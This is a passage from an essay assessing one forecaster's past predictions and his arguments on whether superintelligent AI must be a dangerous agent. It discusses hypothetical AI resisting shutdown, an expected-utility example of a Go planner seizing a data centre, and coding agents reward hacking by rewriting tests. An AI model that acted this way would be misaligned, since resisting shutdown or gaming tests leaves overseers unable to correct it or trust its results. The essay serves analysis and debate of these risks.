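In Alexander's judgement, the paradigm shift that Yudkowsky expected has not happened, but Yudkowsky was basically right that AGI would come sooner than Cotra's median. Rogstad correctly identified the conversion factor as the big unknown and noted that it was changing, and Cotra was most wrong about how fast it would change. But he was too hopeful about how well the report had handled it. He wanted a probability distribution over the conversion factor, but as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation,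 had pointed out, Cotra's model used a single value for algorithmic progress, which made it overconfident. It gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's median forecast. Rogstad was right that estimates can narrow uncertainty, but Cotra's narrowed it too much. Nobody can yet score forecasts of the arrival date itself, partly because people still don't agree on what would count as AGI.

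### The Tesla forecast

Around the end of 2022, Rogstad wrote that he still liked Tesla's stock. The company's revenue had averaged 50% growth a year for nine years, and he saw "no signs of stopping". A commenter called Bernhard said he would be amazed if Tesla managed it for even one more year. Rogstad pointed to new factories in Berlin and Austin that had barely started production. Bernhard replied that Tesla could easily make the cars but wouldn't find buyers for them all, as an enormous recession was coming. Rogstad answered that Teslas were popular, that a large US tax credit was about to start, and that profit margins above 25% left room to cut prices.

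Eleven months later, ESRogs wrote in the thread that Bernhard had been "more right than I expected". Tesla had cut prices a lot and was still going to miss 50% growth. He quoted Gary Black, who put growth in the number of vehicles at 37% for 2023. Black, a fund manager and Tesla optimist, was a source ESRogs had recommended earlier.

Black's estimate was nearly exact, since Tesla's annual results showed deliveries up 38%, to 1.81 million cars. But Rogstad's original forecast was about revenue, which grew by only 19%, so he missed by more than his follow-up suggests. He had treated price cuts as a way to keep growth going, but they help sell more cars while reducing the revenue from each one. If the average price falls by 10%, a company has to sell 67% more cars to raise its revenue by 50%. Bernhard wasn't entirely right either, because Tesla sold over a third more cars and the great recession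 didn't come.

Rogstad still deserves credit for going back, apparently unprompted, and for pointing out a possible mistake in his own argument about the compute cap. But "no signs of stopping" isn't a probability, so nobody can say how surprised he should have been. He did better in early 2017, when he gave Donald Trump a 1 in 6 chance of being impeached during his first term and noted that the 2018 elections could change the odds. Democrats won the House then and impeached Trump in 2019. One event doesn't show that 1 in 6 was a bad estimate, but with enough such forecasts a reader could work out how well calibrated he was.

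### Wording a claim about a space colony

Arbital's claim pages were meant to make opinions comparable in this way. In the discussion of an off-Earth colony, much depended on the wording. Rogstad agreed with a claim that a colony would be about as useful against the risk from AI as a warm scarf. But he thought it would help with dangers that arise on Earth and don't travel easily between planets, such as pandemics and nuclear war. In the Facebook thread he quoted, Robert Wiblin said the real disagreement was about cost, because people could get similar protection on Earth for a fraction of the price.

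Paul Crowley tried to capture this with wording that compared a colony with equally well-funded shelters. Someone replied that his wording was basically the same as the existing claim, but it differs from the claim that a colony would help. If a colony and equally expensive shelters would each reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point, the colony would help, but Crowley's claim would be false.

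Even Crowley's version uses the vague word "much". Rogstad often pressed for more exact wording. In response to a claim that "our community" should move, he asked who the community was and how many of them should go. One could similarly ask how many people the colony would hold and how long it could last without supplies. Better wording wouldn't make the claim testable in the usual sense, since nobody could run the experiment, but it would at least mean that people were voting on the same thing.

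Rogstad also doubted that people should vote on every claim with a probability, and he made an alternative version of one claim that asked for a degree of agreement. Someone who is certain that a colony is slightly better than shelters should give a very low probability to the claim that it is much better, but might still half agree with that claim. If the scale doesn't specify whether a vote means probability or agreement, a vote of 50% could come from this person or from someone with no idea.

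Under the team's plan, rewriting the existing claim as Crowley's comparison would have greyed out the old votes. But when a claim came from one of Benquo's blog posts, Rogstad wanted to leave the wording alone unless Benquo chose to change it, and he added a note on its source. That leaves some badly worded claims in place, but it keeps editors from attributing to people things they never said.

Rogstad thought a vote was the wrong tool for some questions. When asked about public and private discussion, he replied that a probability didn't seem like the right measure. He said people should avoid information hazards (information that could do harm if it spread) and should be able to form opinions in private so that they can think freely. He also saw "tremendous value" in public discussion because it lets many people evaluate ideas and learn from them.

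Rogstad didn't say what to do when these conflict. Often they don't have to, since a person can think in private and publish later. The hard case is an idea that may be dangerous, because its author can't publicly ask whether it is safe without revealing it. If each person who has the idea decides alone, the unilateralist's curse applies, and whoever most underestimates the danger will publish. Consulting a few trusted people first would catch some of these mistakes while keeping the idea mostly private.

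## Whether a highly intelligent AI must be a dangerous agent

Rogstad's five-part comment replied to *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Zvi Mowshowitz, who answered the list in *On AGI Ruin*, called it the definitive collection of Yudkowsky's rants on the subject.

Yudkowsky assumed that his readers already knew two ideas and why they are true. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems and an AI whose goal is to make paperclips would each achieve more with extra computers and less if someone switched them off. If both ideas hold, a very capable agent won't become kind just because it is intelligent,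 and it will probably compete with people for whatever it needs.

Some critics reject orthogonality itself. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thinks anyone who accepts the practical version can't regard education and knowledge as ways to make people morally better. Rogstad, writing as ESRogs, instead said some forms of both ideas persuaded him, but he wasn't confident they would matter for the AIs people will actually build.

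### Prediction and agency

Rogstad thought modern AI systems get their power from compressing data and recognising patterns. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, learned by predicting text, and on one theory brains learn by predicting sensory input. He guessed that this resemblance is deep and explains why both can do impressive things. On this view, deliberate planning is like writing a good prompt, in that it is a fairly simple way to get something useful out of the part of the system that is actually smart.

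Rogstad accepted that a simple agent with a superhuman predictor inside it would still be very scary. But if agency is a separate layer, developers can leave it off. They could get as much work as possible out of passive predictors, perhaps organized as the collection of AI services that researcher Eric Drexler had proposed, and avoid building agents that act freely in the world. Rogstad admitted that this might just be the old case for "tool AI", systems that people use without giving them goals of their own.

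The computer scientist Boaz Barak made a similar argument about GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. He called its pretrained text predictor an "intelligence forklift" that had taken 99.9% of the compute, with a light adapter on top to turn it into a chatbot. He argued that large static models would do most of the intellectual work, though he expected people to build agents too and didn't claim that a human must always stay in the loop.

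Barak's claim could be true without making anyone safer. If agency takes 0.1% of the compute, a careful developer can easily leave it out of a predictor, but someone careless can then easily add it. James Payor made roughly this point in a comment on Rogstad's argument, saying that staying with passive systems was a reasonable path, but that AI researchers love working on open-ended agents and weren't coordinating to stop. Better pattern recognisers would then be like the compute overhang that Rogstad worried about in the debate over a compute cap, because someone could suddenly put them to dangerous use. David Johnston, another commenter, strongly disagreed that restraint was futile. He observed that scientists do sometimes make pathogens more dangerous on purpose, but rarely, because they know it isn't safe, and that fewer dangerous experiments mean a lower chance of disaster over any given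 period.

Steven Byrnes argued against the idea that developers could build a highly intelligent AI without agency. He agreed that brains and GPT-3 both learn by prediction, but he thought a system also needs agency to come up with useful concepts that no human has had. It has to choose what to attend to, which book to reread and which question to ask, and it has to learn which of these choices work. He thought running the agent would be the dangerous part, so developers wouldn't avoid the danger by turning it off once it had built up the knowledge and then querying what it had learned.

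Rogstad asked whether people could avoid this by following the advice of Ought, an AI research organisation, to break a task into steps that humans understand and supervise each one. Byrnes doubted that dividing the task makes anything safer if the system working on a step knows the overall goal and acts to advance it. If the system knows only its own step, he expected the work to stall. He had once worked on teams inventing new devices, where the best solution to a problem with a laser was sometimes to change the algorithm. Nobody would find that solution if the person working on the laser knew nothing about the algorithm.

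He also compared inventing concepts to winning a video game. Each thought opens up further thoughts, and a thinker often can't tell until much later which ones were worth having, so it has to learn by trial and error. An AI that helps invent microscopes might notice that lenses are related to an obscure branch of geometry, make understanding that geometry a temporary goal, and set subgoals for it. Byrnes expected such a system to work out, by default, that taking control of its own off-switch would help it understand microscopes.

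Byrnes is persuasive about invention, but the last step of his argument needs more support. An AI can set itself the goal of learning some geometry without having a view about its off-switch. To resist being switched off, it would have to know that the switch exists, be able to act on it, and choose its actions by their effect on what it learns. In the next part of his comment, Rogstad disputed whether a capable system would meet those conditions.

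Payor asked Rogstad how any system could melt all the world's GPUs, the chips that train AI, without being an open-ended agent. Yudkowsky had used this as an example of a task big enough to stop others from building a dangerous system, though he said he didn't actually advocate it. Rogstad wasn't convinced that a single drastic act was necessary, but he thought a future GPT could at least produce the plan. People could ask it for thousands of rough plans, then have it rate their feasibility, break each one into steps and evaluate them again. A commenter called TekhneMakre replied that a text predictor would be a poor judge of novel engineering, and that the plan would require scientific discoveries, which take goal-directed investigation.

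Johnston worried that a search good enough to find useful plans might also find dangerous ones. Rogstad thought the key question was whether the process that generated the plans was trying to deceive people. If it wasn't, they could add safeguards, such as asking it whether a plan was safe. That is too optimistic, because a plan can do harm without deception. If TekhneMakre is right that the predictor would be wrong about whether a new machine works, it could also be wrong about what the machine would do to bystanders.

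### What a Go program cares about

Yudkowsky once wrote that an AI neither hates nor loves people, but they are made of atoms it can use for something else. Rogstad replied that the AI "does not care about your atoms either". He asked readers to consider the domain of an agent's utility function, the set of things whose states it scores. Humans evolved to care about events in the physical world, while AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, scores positions in a game. Rogstad thought developers could make AlphaGo vastly better at Go and it would still have no reason to break out and seize more computers to think about its next move, because it doesn't model the physical world or even try to win as many games as possible over time.

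Rogstad added the "giant caveat" that developers never train a program on the pure game of Go. They train it on the game as particular hardware runs it, and they reward it according to a number that a computer calculates. The program might therefore find clever and unexpected ways to raise that number without playing well. But Rogstad expected such failures to look like a system short-circuiting, not like a program building a model of the whole universe out of nowhere and starting to care about it.

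Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, replied that "not caring about atoms" can mean several things. One system might be unable to think about anything except a Go board. Another might understand physics well, but the only thing it values for its own sake is winning at Go. Bensinger didn't see why the second system wouldn't seize hardware to win more often. By analogy, someone who cared only about what happens a year from now would still try to shape the months in between.

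Suppose a Go planner predicts a 90% chance of winning on its present hardware and a 99% chance if it takes over a nearby data centre. Its utility function gives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so the takeover has an expected utility of 0.99 against 0.90. The planner therefore chooses the takeover, even though its utility function gives no value to the data centre itself. This can happen only if the planner is able to take over the data centre, its model connects doing so with winning, and it chooses whichever action it predicts is most likely to win. AlphaGo doesn't meet the first two conditions, so Rogstad is right about it. An AI that can write code, use the internet and reason about computers may meet both.

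Rogstad answered that whether a computer keeps running a simulated game is a fact about our world, not about the game. AlphaGo has no preference against being unplugged mid-game unless training gave it one. He thought that assuming otherwise was a kind of anthropomorphism, and that people should examine each system separately. Bensinger had set shutdown aside as an unclear case, since it isn't obvious how an agent that scores only states of a game should score the game's disappearance. Bensinger's point about hardware still holds, because extra computers can affect who wins the game.

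Johnston offered Rogstad better support by questioning whether a trained system chooses whatever it predicts will win. Training produces habits that worked, and these needn't maximise anything. Developers could train one system both to play Go and to predict how changes to its own code would affect its play. The system might correctly predict which changes would help and still never make them, because training had never rewarded it for making them.

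Johnston proposed an experiment in which researchers would train an AI both to predict the results of moves and to choose moves, and would add a cheat button. Pressing the button would always win in the prediction task but would have no effect on the result in the choosing task. Johnston wasn't sure whether the AI would learn to press the button when choosing. If it did, it would be using knowledge from one task to choose actions in another, which is how a narrow goal could come to have effects far outside its domain.

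### Pawns, atoms and shared resources

Rogstad then extended the orthogonality thesis, in a part of his comment headed "Orthogonality squared". An agent's intelligence doesn't determine its goals, and he thought it also doesn't determine what those goals are about. Anyone who plays chess against AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program, will lose. But suppose the person is secretly playing a different game, in which the winner is whoever has the most pawns after ten moves. Rogstad thought a human would have a chance of beating AlphaZero at this game, "even though it cares about pawns". AlphaZero would then win at chess, so both sides would get what they wanted and neither would have any reason to turn the other off.

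The example does show that an agent with superhuman skill at one goal needn't defeat someone who has another. The two goals are compatible here because AlphaZero will give up a pawn for a better position, and the human is happy to take the pawn. Rogstad overstated the opposite point when he said that agents with different goals for the same objects are in a zero-sum conflict, since they can often make a bargain that both prefer to fighting.

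Almost any physical project uses matter and energy, even one that has nothing to do with people. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that a capable enough AI stops trading with people once it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. Similarly, the number of horses fell sharply after cars arrived, and many of the remaining horses are kept because some people like them. Rogstad would reply that instrumental convergence only drives an agent to seek resources in its own domain, as when a chess program trades for a knight while its opponent collects pawns. That holds if the domain excludes physical resources as means as well as ends. But Bensinger's hardware example shows how an agent could value nothing physical for its own sake and still need a lot of physical resources.

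Rogstad's last premise was that dangerous agents are rare among possible programs. Only a tiny fraction of programs are agents, he argued, and only a tiny fraction of agents have goals about the real world. Being an agent also depends on the environment. Rogstad would soon be unable to achieve his goals in outer space without a suit, and AlphaGo wouldn't be formidable at chess without retraining. So people could build a superintelligent system that is an agent in some environment but no threat in ours.

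That argument is about what is possible, and it is a poor guide to what people will build. Few possible arrangements of metal are cars, but people build many cars because they want them. Rogstad recognised this, and expected developers to favour real-world agents "drastically" because those are the useful ones. He thought these agents would become more dangerous the more open-ended their training was. He concluded that people should worry a lot about open-ended agents acting in the real world, and less about intelligence or even agents in general. To him, the important questions were how much freedom developers give their systems, whether they make agents compete in realistic simulations of the world, and which systems society rewards them for building.

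### The agents of 2025 and 2026

Developers did build the agents, and companies now sell models that work alone or in large teams and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Rogstad was right about what developers would favour, and Payor was right to doubt that they would hold back. Holding back puts a developer at a disadvantage against its competitors, and a rival might skimp on alignment for much the same reason.

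The evidence on whether agency is a thin layer is mixed. Today's agents still start from a pretrained predictor, as Rogstad and Barak described, but reinforcement learning now adds a good deal of ability, which is why Kaplan objected to a perplexity limit. If developers get much of a model's skill by rewarding it for completing tasks, they can't remove the agent and keep all of the skill. In 2022, Johnston suggested that most of a system's intelligence comes from wherever developers do most of the optimising, and that this might one day be reinforcement learning. Rogstad thought this was probably right, and agreed that such systems were more likely to be agents and therefore scarier.

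Models trained in this way sometimes exploit flaws in their grading, which researchers call reward hacking. A coding model rewarded for passing tests may rewrite the tests, or write code that works only on them. This behaviour fits Rogstad's prediction about short-circuiting well. The model's goal seems to be narrow and close to the score that training rewards, and nothing suggests that it has goals about how the atoms of the universe are arranged.

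Rogstad's reassurance holds up less well. He contrasted short-circuiting with caring about the whole universe, but an agent can pursue a narrow score by means outside its task. If it can edit files, the easiest way to get a high score may be to change the scoring program. That is a much smaller step than seizing a data centre, but it fits the pattern Bensinger described, in which a system uses whatever affects its goal. Agents based on language models also don't have to build a model of the world from scratch, because they learn a great deal about computers and companies before anyone trains them to act. AlphaGo is a poor guide to these agents because they combine broad knowledge with freedom to act.

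Rogstad's practical conclusion, that people should worry about open-ended agents that act in the real world, holds up better than his argument about domains. Reward hacking gives developers a reason to restrict what such agents can do. It also weakens the hope that a narrow goal will keep an agent in its own domain, though it doesn't show that every intelligent system is dangerous.

### Sudden or gradual progress

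How much warning people get from misbehaviour in weaker systems depends partly on whether AI improves gradually or in jumps. In another comment, ESRogs proposed a simple model with two parameters, the lumpiness of the available discoveries (how far a few big ones outweigh the rest) and the total effort that goes into finding them. In this model, if lumpiness is fixed, more people make progress smoother, so AI would advance more continuously in a world of a trillion people.

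If a year's progress is the sum of n independent discoveries, each with mean size μ and standard deviation σ, its typical variation as a share of the average is σ / (μ√n). Here σ/μ represents lumpiness and n represents effort. If σ equals μ, the variation is 50% with four discoveries a year and 5% with 400. Progress doesn't smooth out this way if one discovery can be bigger than all the others combined, or if many of them depend on the same missing idea.

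Rogstad left the actual values as an open empirical question. He thought discoveries might be so lumpy that progress would be sudden even with tens of trillions of dollars going into AI. But he leaned towards expecting smooth progress, because a developer with a brilliant insight still has to solve many ordinary problems to use it, and luck on those tends to average out.

In the replies to *AGI Ruin*, a commenter called Vaniver gave an example of a lump, contrasting memorising a bigger times table, which a system can do a little at a time, with understanding how arithmetic works. Vaniver guessed that a neural network that can either memorise answers or learn to multiply will probably show a sudden jump in how many sums it gets right. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed that abilities sometimes appear abruptly. He still thought it much safer to raise the stakes gradually, for example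 by slowly increasing how much work an AI does without close supervision, than to give a new model an unprecedented and dangerous job.

A commenter on Rogstad's model objected that its predictions depend on how one defines a field. Small startups sometimes succeed where large companies have put in more effort and failed. Rogstad didn't think this was a problem, because the model implies that progress will be jumpier in a narrower field. A startup's success looks sudden within its own field, but startups are small compared with the world economy, and at the time he wrote, no company had gone from nothing to a trillion-dollar valuation in under a decade. He thought the world economy was the right scale for judging whether one AI project could rival the rest of the world.

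The commenter accepted this but asked how to average progress across the parts of a broad field. On some measures, the Manhattan Project might be only a small jump in military technology as a whole. Rogstad's model doesn't specify how to weight the parts, because the right weights depend on the worry. If someone worries that an AI will break into other people's computers, a sudden jump in its hacking ability matters a lot, even if the average over all its abilities barely changes.
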